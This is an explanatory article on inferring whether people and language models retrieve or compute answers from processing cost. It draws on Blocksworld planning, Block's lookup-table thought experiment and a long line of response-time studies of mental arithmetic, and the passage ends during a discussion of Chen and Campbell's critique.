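# Using processing cost to tell retrieval from computation in people and language models

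## What is the difference between retrieving an answer and computing it?

Most adults who learned their multiplication tables remember that 7 × 8 is 56, but few remember 17 × 8, so they work it out, perhaps by adding 10 × 8 to 7 × 8, and take a little longer to reach 136. Psychologists have used such delays since the 1860s to study mental processes they can't observe directly, a method called mental chronometry. Researchers have recently begun to reason similarly about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually measure a model's effort by how much text it generates before it answers.

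The reasoning goes from the cost of an answer to the process behind it:

1. A system that has stored the answer to a problem produces it at about the same cost, however many steps it would take to derive that answer.
2. A system that derives the answer one step at a time pays for every step, so its cost rises with the number of steps.
3. Across problems that differ in their number of steps and are otherwise alike, this system's cost rises with the number of steps.
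4. So the system probably derived its answers.

If the cost in line 3 stays flat, the system probably had the answers stored. A rising cost refutes pure storage, provided that stored answers have a flat cost, but it makes step-by-step derivation only probable, since some other process might produce the same rise. The inference also depends on the problems being otherwise alike. For example, 17 × 8 takes more steps than 7 × 8, but it also has an extra digit to read and a longer answer to say, and most people meet it less often.

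A system's *cost profile* is how the time it takes, or the amount of text it generates, changes as problems get harder on some chosen measure. The *slope* is the extra time or text needed for each added unit of difficulty.

### Three ways to restack three blocks

"Working it out" covers two different processes, and the puzzle Blocksworld shows the difference better than arithmetic does. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and the task is to rearrange them to match a given goal by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack. Slaney and Thiébaux concede in *Blocks World* that the puzzle has little direct practical significance, but it has been by far the most common example in AI planning research since the 1960s.

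Helmert's (2026) lecture course at the University of Basel, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, includes a problem with three blocks, A, B and C. C stands on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top. The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

A system could store this plan under this exact pair of start and goal. Given the problem, it would find the matching entry and output the three moves. This is *instance retrieval*, producing an answer stored for this very problem. The process doesn't depend on what moving a block does, so if the entry contained nonsense, the system would output it in the same way.

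Another system might follow a recipe. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018), a paper that introduces images of such puzzles, describes a recipe that solves every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks. Here only C is off the table, so the system moves C to the table, then puts B on C and A on B. This is *procedure execution*, carrying out a known sequence of steps on a new problem without choosing among alternatives.

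A system that knows only the rules has to look for a plan. It has three legal first moves: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. Moving B onto C matches part of the goal, but it buries A under both of the other blocks, so B must come off again. Suppose the system tries every one-move sequence, then every two-move sequence, and so on. Three blocks have thirteen possible arrangements, and the system must work out the legal moves from at least five of them before it reaches the goal. This is *search*, which means generating and comparing alternative steps until finding a solution.

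All three systems end up with the same plan, but only the one that searches picks its moves by what they lead to. Selecting actions because they lead to a goal, given what the actions do, is *means-end inference*. Following the recipe doesn't require it, as adding a fourth block shows. Suppose the tower of C, B and A already stands with D beside it, and the goal is the same tower with D on top. One move is enough, but the recipe uses five, because it takes the tower apart and rebuilds it before adding D. Whoever devised the recipe presumably thought about ends and means, but a system can follow it without doing so.

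The usual contrast between remembering and computing obscures the difference between following a known procedure and searching for a solution. Both count as *computation*, in the sense of deriving an answer through intermediate steps. A schoolchild doing long multiplication is computing, and each digit adds work, but the child doesn't choose which steps to take. So a rising processing cost can be evidence against instance retrieval without showing whether any means-end inference took place.

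*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as search, but its formal definition requires only that the next step and the stopping point depend on intermediate results. The block recipe meets this definition because the state of the table determines which block moves next and when to stop, even though the recipe never compares possible moves.

### What each process should cost

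In the ideal case, the amount of processing follows a different pattern for each of the three processes. Let *a* be the fixed amount of processing needed to take in the problem and give the answer.

| Process | Idealised cost | What the cost follows |
|---|---|---|
| Instance retrieval | *a* | Nothing in the derivation: the profile is flat |
| Procedure execution | *a* + *bk* | *k*, the number of steps carried out, at a cost of *b* each |
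| Search | *a* + *cN* | *N*, the number of alternatives examined, at a cost of *c* each |

Researchers often measure *N* for planning programs as the number of *nodes expanded*, which are the states whose successors the program generates before it finds a solution. *N* can grow very fast. With three options at every point and nothing to guide the choice, there are 27 possible sequences of three moves and 59,049 of ten.

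These predictions separate the processes only if the experimenter picks the right measure of difficulty. In the Blocksworld task of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of language models on puzzles, the number of possible arrangements grows factorially with the number of blocks, while the shortest solution grows only about linearly. The processing needed to follow a recipe should grow with the length of the plan, whereas the processing needed for an unguided search should track the number of arrangements much more closely. But a well-guided search may examine few states off the path to the goal, in which case its processing will grow much like the recipe's.

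The exact task also matters. Helmert notes that simple algorithms find some plan for any Blocksworld problem in time proportional to the number of blocks, whereas finding the *shortest* plan is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every problem as the number of blocks grows. But a system whose plans are always short isn't necessarily searching. The programs in Slaney and Thiébaux's *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* produce plans close to the shortest, still in linear time, and handle ten thousand blocks in a second.

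Reusing partial results falls between retrieval and computation. Someone who works out 17 × 8 as 80 + 56 has retrieved the 56, and once they have 136, they only need to add 8 to find 18 × 8. The amount of processing then depends on how far the problem is from the nearest stored result, so it can be small even for a problem that would take many steps from scratch. A shallow slope may therefore mean that a system had stored most of the answer and computed the rest.

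### Storage, and Block's machine

Retrieval takes little time but a lot of memory. Helmert counts 501 arrangements of five blocks and 58,941,091 of ten. A complete table needs an entry for every pair of start and goal, so it needs 251,001 entries for five blocks and about 3.5 quadrillion for ten. For eighteen blocks it needs about 3.5 × 10³⁵, far more than any possible storage device could hold, while the recipe is two lines long for any number of blocks.

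So a system that solves large, randomly chosen problems is almost certainly not reading the plans out of a complete table. The argument doesn't rule out a partial table, because a system needs entries only for the problems it is given, and the few hundred problems in a published test would take up little storage. Nwadike and colleagues describe how a test of reasoning can turn into a test of memory when a language model's training data contains the test problems or near-duplicates of them.

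In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses using only a lookup table. Its programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each of the judge's replies, keeping only the conversations that match the exchange so far. Every reply is sensible, but Block argued that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

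Block considered the objection that the list would be too large to exist. On rough assumptions, it would hold some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that his target was a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine need only be logically possible. That seems right, and it doesn't affect the storage argument, which concerns what real systems can hold. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his larger conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The dispute doesn't affect the narrower point that outputs alone may not reveal the process that produced them. In the block puzzle, for example, all three systems produced the same three moves, and nobody could tell from the moves which system had produced them.

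Timing might distinguish retrieval from computation when outputs alone do not. In a variant of Block's machine, the conversations form a branching tree, and the machine follows one branch for each reply. It does the same amount of work whether the programmers needed a second or a week to think of the reply.

### Tokens and forward passes

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token by one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. A standard model has the same number of layers for an easy problem as for a hard one. Nwadike and colleagues explain that one pass can therefore carry out a fixed sequence of operations, but cannot continue for as many steps as a problem needs. Generating text overcomes this limit because each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and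 build on it. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to generate intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before it answers. The length of the trace, counted in *reasoning tokens*, is the closest equivalent to a response time, though it may differ from the minimum number of tokens the problem requires.

### Timing the mind

For people, the measure is *response time*, the time between the presentation of a problem and the answer. The idea of using it to isolate a mental process came from research on nerves. In 1850, Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of nerve signals in frogs. He stimulated a nerve at two distances from the muscle and subtracted one delay from the other. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied the same subtraction to thought in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868, "The Speed of Mental Processes"). He planned to add an extra mental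 act to a simple reaction and measure how much longer the reaction took.

In the earliest of these experiments people had electrodes on both feet and signalled with the hand on the side of the shock. Sometimes they knew in advance which foot would receive it, and sometimes they did not. Not knowing added about 0.066 seconds, after a small correction for the slower left hand. Donders took this as the time needed to recognise the side and choose the hand. He later split the two, as Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders* explains, with three tasks:

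- respond to the only light there is;
- respond to one light and ignore another;
- respond to each of two lights with its own button.

Subtracting the single-light time from the respond-or-ignore time gives the time for discrimination. Subtracting the respond-or-ignore time from the two-button time gives the time for choice.

The weak point of Donders's subtraction is its assumption that adding an act leaves everything else unchanged. Donders himself objected to a similar assumption in other people's work. Helmholtz's experiments on human subjects relied on the assumption that the process in the brain takes equally long wherever one stimulates the skin.

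A century later Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, found a way to avoid adding a new kind of act: he varied how many times people had to perform the same one. Eight students each saw a random series of one to six digits. Two seconds after the series ended a warning signal came, then a test digit, and they pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not. They made errors on only 1.3 percent of trials. With *s* for the number of digits in memory, the average response time in milliseconds was close to

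response time = 397.2 + 37.9 × *s*

This straight line accounted for 99.4 percent of the variance in the average times. Sternberg interpreted the slope as the time needed to compare the test digit with one digit in memory, and the 397.2 milliseconds as the time for everything that does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the digit and moving the hand. When six other students worked with fixed, practised sets of one, two or four digits, the slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit.

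If people stopped at the first match, they would check only about half the list on average when the answer was "yes", so the slope for "yes" would be half the slope for "no". Excluding one-digit lists, the two slopes were nearly equal. Sternberg inferred that people scan the whole list even after they have found the digit. He also warned that a straight line alone cannot rule out parallel comparisons, and he used a further calculation to argue against one class of parallel comparisons.

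Sternberg's students were retrieving something from memory in the everyday sense, yet their response times rose with the number of items they had to check, even though there was nothing to derive. The flat profile of instance retrieval therefore means only that retrieval time doesn't depend on how many steps a derivation would take. It may still depend on how many items are stored. Within a few years, psychologists were fitting the same kind of line to children's addition times, using the number of counts instead of the number of digits scanned.

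## How did response times separate counting from remembering in arithmetic?

An American first grader, who is about six years old, can work out 2 + 6 by counting, but there are several ways to count. Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Counting Models for Performance Data Addition Facts*, described them with an imaginary counter that can do two things: jump to a starting number and go up by one. The jump takes the same time whatever the number is, and so does each step up. The time for a problem is then

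*T* = α + β*x*

where *x* is the number of steps, β is the slope and α is the fixed time, which here includes the jump. The value of *x* depends on how the child counts:

| Counter starts at | Then adds | Steps for 2 + 6 | Steps for 6 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | both numbers | 8 | 8 |
| the first number | the second | 6 | 2 |
| the second number | the first | 2 | 6 |
| the smaller number | the larger | 6 | 6 |
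| the larger number | the smaller | 2 | 2 |

Psychologists call the last of these the *min model*, because the number of steps equals the minimum of the two numbers.

Thirty first graders answered every problem with a sum of up to 5 by pressing one of six buttons, once a day for three days. On the third day their times fitted the min model best, with α at 3.26 seconds and β at 0.71 seconds. Their teachers don't seem to have taught them this method, so the times were the only evidence that they used it. Suppes and Groen were cautious because the smaller number is never more than 2 in sums this small, and children might have special tricks for adding 0 or 1. They also pointed out that a model in which children scan a stored table of answers could make exactly the same predictions.

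Groen and John Parkman published a larger test in 1972. As Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, describe it, first graders solved problems up to 5 + 4 and pressed buttons labelled 0 to 9. Groen and Parkman compared the same five ways of counting, and the min model again predicted the times best. Each extra count added about 410 milliseconds:

response time = *a* + 410 × min(*m*, *n*)

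Here *m* and *n* are the two numbers, and *a* is again the fixed time. The equation implies that 5 + 4 takes 1,230 milliseconds longer than 5 + 1, because it needs three more counts, while 5 + 1 and 3 + 1 take equally long.

The children took about the same short time on ties, which add a number to itself, whether the number was small or large. The min model predicts that 4 + 4 takes 1,230 milliseconds longer than 1 + 1. Groen and Parkman concluded that the children had memorised the ties. This is close to the ideal case for inferring a process from response times, because the same children read the same digits and pressed the same buttons for both kinds of problem, yet their times rose steeply with the smaller number only on problems that weren't ties.

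### Fifty counts a second

The min model also fit adults' response times best, but with a slope of only 20 milliseconds. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) found similar slopes in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*. They asked 30 adults to point to the answers on a number line, and the slopes were 26 and 21 milliseconds in two sets of additions.

If the slope is the time for one count, adults count 50 numbers a second, about twenty times as fast as the first graders and nearly twice as fast as Sternberg's students compared digits. Groen and Parkman thought 20 milliseconds implausibly fast for counting and proposed that adults remember the answers to small additions. (Barrouillet and Thevenot argue that adults may in fact count this fast, through long practice.)

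But if adults always remember the answer, and remembering takes the same time for every problem, the slope should be zero. Groen and Parkman's solution was that memory occasionally fails. Suppose adults retrieve the answer on 95% of trials and fall back on counting, at a child's speed, on the other 5%. The average slope is then

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 410 = 20.5 milliseconds per count

which is almost exactly what they observed.

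In a made-up example, people retrieve the answer in 95 of every 100 trials and count in the other five. Retrieval always takes 700 milliseconds, and counting takes 700 milliseconds plus 410 for each count. The average time is then 720.5 milliseconds when the smaller number is 1 and 802.5 when it is 5, a rise of 20.5 milliseconds per count. But when the smaller number is 5, each trial takes either 700 or 2,750 milliseconds, and none takes close to 802.5. A psychologist who read the average slope as the duration of a mental step would conclude that each count takes 20.5 milliseconds instead of 410.

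The calculation shows only that a mixture could produce the adult slope. Widaman, Geary and colleagues (1989) note in *A Componential Model for Mental Addition* that it assumes adults count no faster than first graders. If adults count twice as fast, they must count on 10% of trials to produce the same slope. The averages determine only the product of how often adults count and how long each step takes, so the 5% is a guess that fits the data, not a measurement. The calculation also assumes that adults count equally often on small and large problems. If memory fails more often on large ones, the average response time rises with problem size for that reason too.

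### The same trouble with the children

Groen's 1967 doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, set out to fit counting models to each child's data, partly because nobody knew whether estimates from a group held for its members. But studying children separately doesn't help if each child switches between methods.

In a 1987 study, Robert Siegler timed young children on simple additions and also used their own accounts of how they had solved each problem. His *Transitions in Strategy Choices* reports that the times, averaged over all trials, rose in a straight line with the smaller of the two numbers, as in earlier studies. Those averages alone would have led him to the usual conclusion that first and second graders consistently count up from the larger number, but the children reported doing so on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches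 in all, and most children used at least three.

Siegler then sorted the trials by the strategy the children said they had used. On trials where they reported counting up from the larger number, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in response times, more than in the unsorted data. For every other reported strategy, it accounted for less than 40%. This supports the children's reports as well as the model, because children who made up their reports would be unlikely to produce times that fit the model best on the trials where they reported counting up.

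The min model fit children's average times even though they counted up from the larger number, as it assumes, on only about a third of trials. Siegler's computer simulation of children's choices suggests part of the reason. Like the children, the simulation mostly retrieves the answer from memory when both numbers are small and mostly counts from one when both are large. Slow methods therefore replace fast ones as the smaller number grows, so the average time rises with the smaller number even on trials where nobody counts up from the larger.

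### Why a remembered answer can take longer

Both adults and children are slower and make more errors in arithmetic when the numbers are larger, which is called the *problem-size effect*. Groen and Parkman attributed it to counting because they assumed that people recall all remembered answers equally fast. Most later psychologists dropped this assumption and argued that people take longer to recall the answers to larger problems.

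Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia made the first case for this in 1978. They found that adults' times followed the square of the sum better than the smaller number. Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues (2001), in *Storage and retrieval of addition facts*, give their equation:

response time = 906 + 1.15 × (*m* + *n*)²

By this equation, 2 + 3 takes 935 milliseconds and 8 + 9 takes 1,238. If people counted one number at a time, response times should rise in a straight line rather than the curve this equation describes. Ashcraft and Battaglia suggested that people search a mental version of the printed addition table, moving out from zero along a row and a column until the two paths meet, and that the entries for larger numbers lie further apart. People would then spend the time searching memory, as in Sternberg's experiments.

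The evidence for the curve was weak. Barrouillet and Thevenot point out that the study had only 12 participants and that the sum and its square had a correlation of 0.966 across its problems, so it was hard to distinguish a line from a curve with these data. Widaman and colleagues objected that if the spacing in the table follows the square of each number, the distance to the answer for 5 + 3 is 25 + 9 = 34, but the equation uses 8² = 64. In their own data, from 23 students, the product of the two numbers predicted the times best. All of these predictors increase together, so it was hard to settle on a theory by comparing small differences in fit.

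Later explanations put less weight on the layout of a table and more on how people learn arithmetic. Ashcraft came to think that practice was critical. Schoolbooks print large problems less often than small ones, so people learn them less well and take longer to recall them. According to Butterworth and colleagues, the frequency of a problem in schoolbooks accounted for about 15–25% of the variance in college-age adults' response times. They also note that adding zero and adding a number to itself are the fastest problems for a given sum but by no means the most frequent, which is awkward for this account.

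In Siegler's explanation, a child who counts to solve 3 + 5 will sometimes get 7 or 9, and each answer the child states becomes linked to the problem. Larger problems take more counts, so they produce more mistakes and leave more wrong answers in memory. In Siegler's simulation, the links for 2 + 1 are "peaked", with 80% of their total strength on 3, so 80% of attempts to remember produce 3. The links for 3 + 5 are "flat", with their strength spread over several answers. If the link to the retrieved answer is too weak, the simulation doesn't state that answer and chooses a method again, which takes more time.

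Jamie Campbell instead emphasised interference during recall. A problem also activates the answers to similar problems, which compete with the correct one. For example, 8 × 6 may bring up 56 as well as 48. Campbell argued that large numbers seem closer together than small ones, so large problems have more similar neighbours and there is more interference.

Experiments support roles for both practice and interference. In a 1995 study that Barrouillet and Thevenot describe, Jane Zbrodoff used sums with letters, such as A + 3, to control how often people practised each one and how much the problems overlapped. The problem-size effect appeared when she combined unequal practice with interference between problems. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025), in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, gave 32 students 106 multiplications such as 3 × 17. For each problem, they counted the single-digit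 multiplication facts that share a digit with the problem or its answer. Problem size explained 9.4% of the variance in response times, and the number of overlapping facts explained a further 36.9%. The second figure fell to 13.7% when they left out multiples of 10 and 11, which people can solve by a simple rule, so those problems probably account for much of the larger figure. Many of the problems also need some calculation, but the researchers had earlier found that overlap predicted response times for single-digit multiplication too.

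*The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* (Prado, Lu and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which adults educated in China said they solved single-digit multiplications almost entirely from memory, but were still slower on larger ones. This slowdown, called the problem-size effect, was smaller than in North Americans, who reported using both memory and calculation. Prado and colleagues then scanned the brains of 27 Chinese and 26 American adults. Large problems raised activity more in the Chinese group in regions that process the sounds of words, and more in the American group in a region linked to calculation. This is consistent with the effect coming mostly from recall in the Chinese group and mostly from calculation in the American group, though brain activity is only indirect evidence of the process people used.

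So retrieving a stored answer need not take the same time for every problem. Siegler's account makes it especially hard to infer the process from response times, because it explains why remembering an answer might take longer when working it out takes more steps. Children make more mistakes on problems with more steps, and those mistakes slow recall years later, after they have stopped taking the steps. A rise in response time therefore can't by itself show that answers aren't stored, but the size of the rise is still some evidence about the process. By Ashcraft and Battaglia's equation, 8 + 9 takes adults about 300 milliseconds longer than 2 + 3, which is less than first graders needed for a single count.

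### Asking people how they did it

Remembering and calculating may both slow down on larger problems, so it helps to know which one a person used on a given trial. In 1996, Jo-Anne LeFevre, Greg Sadesky and Jeffrey Bisanz extended Siegler's approach to adults. Sixteen adults solved each of the 100 additions with numbers from 0 to 9 once and said how they solved each one. Barrouillet and Thevenot report that the adults said they remembered the answer on more than 80% of small problems, but on only 47% of large ones (sums above 10), not counting ties. For the rest, they used slower methods, such as turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5.

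A change in methods can produce a problem-size effect even when no single method slows down. Suppose that remembering always takes 700 milliseconds and every other method takes 1,300, however large the numbers are. The average is 820 milliseconds when 80% of answers come from memory and rises to 1,018 when 47% do.

LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz concluded that this kind of switching caused most of the effect. On trials where people said they had remembered the answer, the effect was much smaller and not very regular, but it didn't disappear. The study had only 16 people, who attempted each problem once, so it couldn't show much about the exact shape of the remaining effect.

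Reports of method can also correct mistaken conclusions about speed. In *Cognitive Addition*, Geary and Wiley (1991) compared 60 young adults with 60 adults aged 60 to 82 on 40 simple additions, and recorded the method used on every trial. The older group took longer overall, but on the trials where people retrieved the answer, Geary and Wiley found no reliable difference in the rate of retrieval itself. The older adults may have been slower to read the digits and say the answer, rather than to recall it. They also used a more mature mix of methods, so averaging over all trials would have combined an advantage in method with a disadvantage in speed.

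This evidence depends on people knowing what they did and reporting it accurately. In a later study of four- and five-year-olds, Siegler and Eric Jenkins videotaped children as they discovered how to count up from the larger number. Some said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. Elizabeth Kirk and Ashcraft warned in 2001 that instructions can affect adults' strategy reports, a criticism that Prado and colleagues repeat. People may report more counting if the experimenter explains at length that many people count or break problems up, and more remembering if the experimenter stresses memory. If so, a figure such as LeFevre's 47% partly reflects how the experimenter phrased the question.

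People may say "I just knew it" because the answer came quickly, in which case their report adds little information beyond the response time. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) defend the possibility that some of these quick answers come from automatic counting.

### Where the curves cross

Another way to look for a mixture is to use all the response times instead of their average, and to ask people nothing. van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn (2014), in *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*, explain how this works for two strategies. Each strategy has its own distribution of response times, which is a curve showing how often each time occurs. If a person uses the first strategy on a proportion *p* of trials, the combined curve is

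*g*(*t*) = *p* *f*₁(*t*) + (1 − *p*) *f*₂(*t*)

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the curves for the two strategies. Now take a time *t*₀ at which those two curves cross, so that *f*₁(*t*₀) = *f*₂(*t*₀). At that time *p* drops out of the equation, and *g*(*t*₀) = *f*₁(*t*₀) for every mixture. Both strategies produce this response time equally often, so replacing some trials of one with trials of the other makes no difference to how often it occurs. Every mixture of the two must therefore pass through the same point. This is the *fixed-point property*.

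An example from the paper shows how a common crossing point can distinguish a mixture of two strategies from a single strategy that slows down, even when the average times are the same. In the mixture, the two strategies have bell-shaped response-time curves with means of 1 and 3 and the same spread. Three conditions use the slower strategy on 10%, 30% and 90% of trials, which gives average times of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.8. The three combined curves all cross at 2. If people instead had only one strategy, which got slower from one condition to the next and gave the same three averages, the curves would cross in pairs at 1.4, 2.0 and 2.2.

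The test needs at least three conditions, because two overlapping curves will usually cross somewhere and there is no other crossing point to compare with that one. It also needs statistics that can support the absence of a difference, since the crossing points are predicted to be the same. Van Maanen and colleagues use a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit one shared crossing point with how well they fit several different ones.

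The test works only if the conditions change how often people use each strategy but not how long each strategy takes, which is a serious limitation for mental arithmetic. Groen and Parkman's proposed mixture would fail the test if the conditions were problems of different sizes, because counting takes longer when there is more to count. An experimenter would have to keep the problems the same and get people to count more or less often. The test also covers only two strategies, while the children Siegler studied used five.

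The fixed-point test isn't very accurate either. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, checked it on data where they knew the strategies. They had told 44 people to choose between lotteries, sometimes by calculating which was worth more on average and sometimes by picking the one they liked. The researchers then mixed the two kinds of trial in known proportions and used the test to try to detect the mixture. If guessing scores 50% and a perfect test scores 100%, the best average result was 64%. People also got faster during the session. When the researchers drew the trials for different conditions from different parts of the session, the test did no better than guessing, because the response-time distributions for the two strategies had changed.

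## What happens to the timing when practice makes a procedure fast?

With practice, people may take the same steps more quickly, or they may stop taking the steps and remember the answer. Either change makes response time rise less with the number of steps in the procedure, so either could explain why Groen and Parkman found a much shallower slope in adults than in first graders.

### A race between counting and memory

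Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that with practice, people switch from computing answers to remembering them. Beginners have only a general procedure, such as counting. Each time they solve a problem, they store a separate memory of it, called a *trace*, which includes the answer. When they meet the problem again, they start counting and retrieving its traces at the same time, and give whichever answer arrives first. In this theory, people get faster only because they have more traces, since practice doesn't speed up the counting or the retrieval of any single trace.

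Some made-up numbers show why more traces help. Suppose a trace takes 1, 3 or 5 seconds to retrieve, with equal probability, so that one trace takes 3 seconds on average. Two traces have nine equally likely combinations of times. The faster trace takes 1 second in five of them, 3 seconds in three of them and 5 seconds in one. Its average time is

(5 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 5) / 9 ≈ 2.1 seconds

The average falls to 1.7 seconds with three traces and to 1.4 seconds with four. Each new trace adds another chance of a quick retrieval, but it helps less than the one before because one of the others is probably quick already.

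Now suppose that counting takes 1 second plus half a second per count, and that it races against the traces:

| Traces stored | Average time, two counts | Average time, five counts | Slope per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 s | 3.50 s | 500 ms |
| 1 | 1.67 s | 2.50 s | 278 ms |
| 2 | 1.44 s | 1.94 s | 167 ms |
| 5 | 1.13 s | 1.27 s | 45 ms |
| 10 | 1.02 s | 1.03 s | 6 ms |

The slope falls sharply because a longer count gives memory retrieval more time to finish first. With five memory traces, the slope is 45 milliseconds per counting step, although each step still takes 500 milliseconds to carry out.

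Memory can finish first even when a typical trace is slower than the procedure. In one set of Logan's simulations, traces took 500 milliseconds on average and the procedures took between 350 and 450. After 32 presentations of a problem, memory finished first 76% of the time, because retrieval takes only as long as the fastest trace.

Logan also derived the shape of the learning curve:

response time = *a* + *bN*<sup>−*c*</sup>

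Here *N* is the number of times a person has met the problem, *a* is the time that practice cannot remove, *b* is the time that practice can remove, and *c* is the learning rate. Most theories of skill predict a curve like this for the average time. Logan's theory also predicts that the spread of the times shrinks at the same rate *c*, which no other theory had predicted.

### Arithmetic with letters

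Adults have already practised ordinary addition for years, so psychologists need unfamiliar sums to watch the change happen. In *alphabet arithmetic*, people add a number to a letter by counting through the alphabet, so A + 2 = C is true. To check E + 5 = K, people count F, G, H, I, J and answer "false". They typically take about 1 second plus 400–500 milliseconds for each count.

Logan trained people on ten letters from one half of the alphabet, either A to J or K to T. Each letter appeared with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, once in a true equation and once in a false one that was off by one letter. Everyone saw each of the 80 problems 72 times over 12 sessions, or 5,760 trials in all. By the last session the slope was close to zero. In a thirteenth session, the two groups swapped letters. They slowed down a great deal, and the slope went back up to about 400 milliseconds per count.

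The thirteenth session is better evidence about the process than the first twelve. The falling slope in those twelve shows only that each extra count added less time than before. If people had become better at counting through the alphabet, they should have kept some of their speed on the new letters. They lost almost all of it, as the theory predicts if they had stored answers to 80 particular problems. The comparison also keeps the people, the task and the number of counts the same, and changes only whether people had seen the problems before.

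This test doesn't rule out faster counting, because the new letters need different counting steps as well as different answers. Someone who has practised going from C to D to E may do it very quickly and still be slow from M to N to O. A sharper test would train people on D + 2 and D + 4 and then give them D + 3. Stored answers to the first two problems wouldn't help with D + 3, but faster steps through E, F and G would. A slope near zero is still hard to explain by faster counting, because each step would have to take almost no time.

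People's own accounts also suggest that they were using memory. Times on the + 5 problems dropped abruptly after about 24 presentations, and several people said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. Logan did the same when he tried the task, remembering E + 5 = J as the psychologist E. J. Gibson and G + 5 = L as Gordon Logan. He conceded that the sudden drop doesn't fit a strict version of the race theory, which predicts a smooth speed-up.

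In 1997 the psychologist Timothy Rickard reported a similar difficulty in two experiments with other invented arithmetic. People had switched completely to memory by about the 60th time they saw a problem, and what they learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised. But the learning curve above fit only when Rickard separated the trials on which people used the procedure from those on which they used memory. He concluded that the results count against Logan's theory and in favour of one with a separate learning curve for each strategy. Both theories say that people end up remembering the answers, though they disagree about how people get there from counting.

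### Counting too fast to notice

Ordinary addition may be different. Barrouillet and Thevenot argue that adults add by counting quickly, without noticing it. They timed 91 French students who solved all 16 addition problems with numbers from 1 to 4, six times each. Leaving out ties such as 2 + 2, the average time rose by 20 milliseconds for each unit of the sum, as in Groen and Parkman's adults. Raising the first number by one added 16 milliseconds, and raising the second by one added 23.

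If people always remembered these answers, it's hard to see why 4 + 1 should take longer than 3 + 1, since both are very easy and familiar. Differences in practice seem too small to explain the slope. People recognise a word that occurs 60 times per million words only about 15 milliseconds more slowly than one that occurs 3,000 times, but the students took 95 milliseconds longer to answer 2 + 4 than 2 + 1.

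The averages hid large differences between students. Fifteen of the 91 had practically no slope for either number, and they were the fastest, at 629 milliseconds on average. Forty-four had a slope for both numbers and averaged 761 milliseconds. Barrouillet and Thevenot concluded that fewer than a fifth of the students mainly remembered the answers. The slope was 8 milliseconds for students who did best on tests of working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it) and 26 milliseconds for those who did worst.

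Twenty milliseconds per step is much faster than silent counting, which takes adults about 150 milliseconds per number. But people may not need to say the numbers to themselves. Other experiments suggest that people can run through a list of words they have just heard at about 40 milliseconds per word, and they know the number sequence far better than any such list.

This first study had no reports of method, so some of the students may have counted slowly and deliberately. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, therefore tested 90 students in Geneva on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A week later the students solved every sum once more and said how they had done it. The main analysis covered 51 students who said they remembered the answers to all the sums with two different numbers up to 4, and to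 at least 90% of all sums up to 10. It used only the sums they said they remembered:

| Type of sum (up to 10) | Example | Extra time per unit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two different numbers, both 4 or less | 3 + 2 | 47 ms |
| Ties | 3 + 3 | 8 ms |
| 1 plus a number above 4 | 6 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums with a number above 4 | 5 + 3 | −5 ms (no reliable slope) |

The slope was steepest for the easiest sums. Recall doesn't easily explain this pattern, because children learn these sums first, practise them most and should have few similar facts to confuse them with. Groen and Parkman's idea that memory occasionally fails doesn't help much either, because memory would have to fail on 3 + 2 but almost never on 5 + 3.

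Uittenhove and colleagues proposed that people solve small sums by counting, using a method that works only for numbers of items they can attend to at once, up to about four. To solve 3 + 2, a person represents the 3 as three items and matches them to "1, 2, 3" in the number sequence, then matches two more items to "4, 5". The last number is the answer. This takes five steps, so the time depends on the sum rather than the smaller number. For numbers above 4, people remember the answer or use some other method. The counting ends before people become aware of any of its steps, which is why they report that the answer just came to them.

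This account also contradicts the assumption in Logan's theory that the procedure takes as long after practice as before. If counting gets faster too, retrieval may not finish first on the smallest sums. Logan acknowledged that the procedure might speed up but expected retrieval to finish first anyway.

### The same times from recall

Chen and Campbell (2017) argued in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition* that the Geneva times don't fit fast counting very well. Both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take five steps, yet the 51 students took 795 milliseconds on the first and 843 on the second. It would also be odd for people to automate counting out both numbers, since most children abandon that method for counting up from the larger number.

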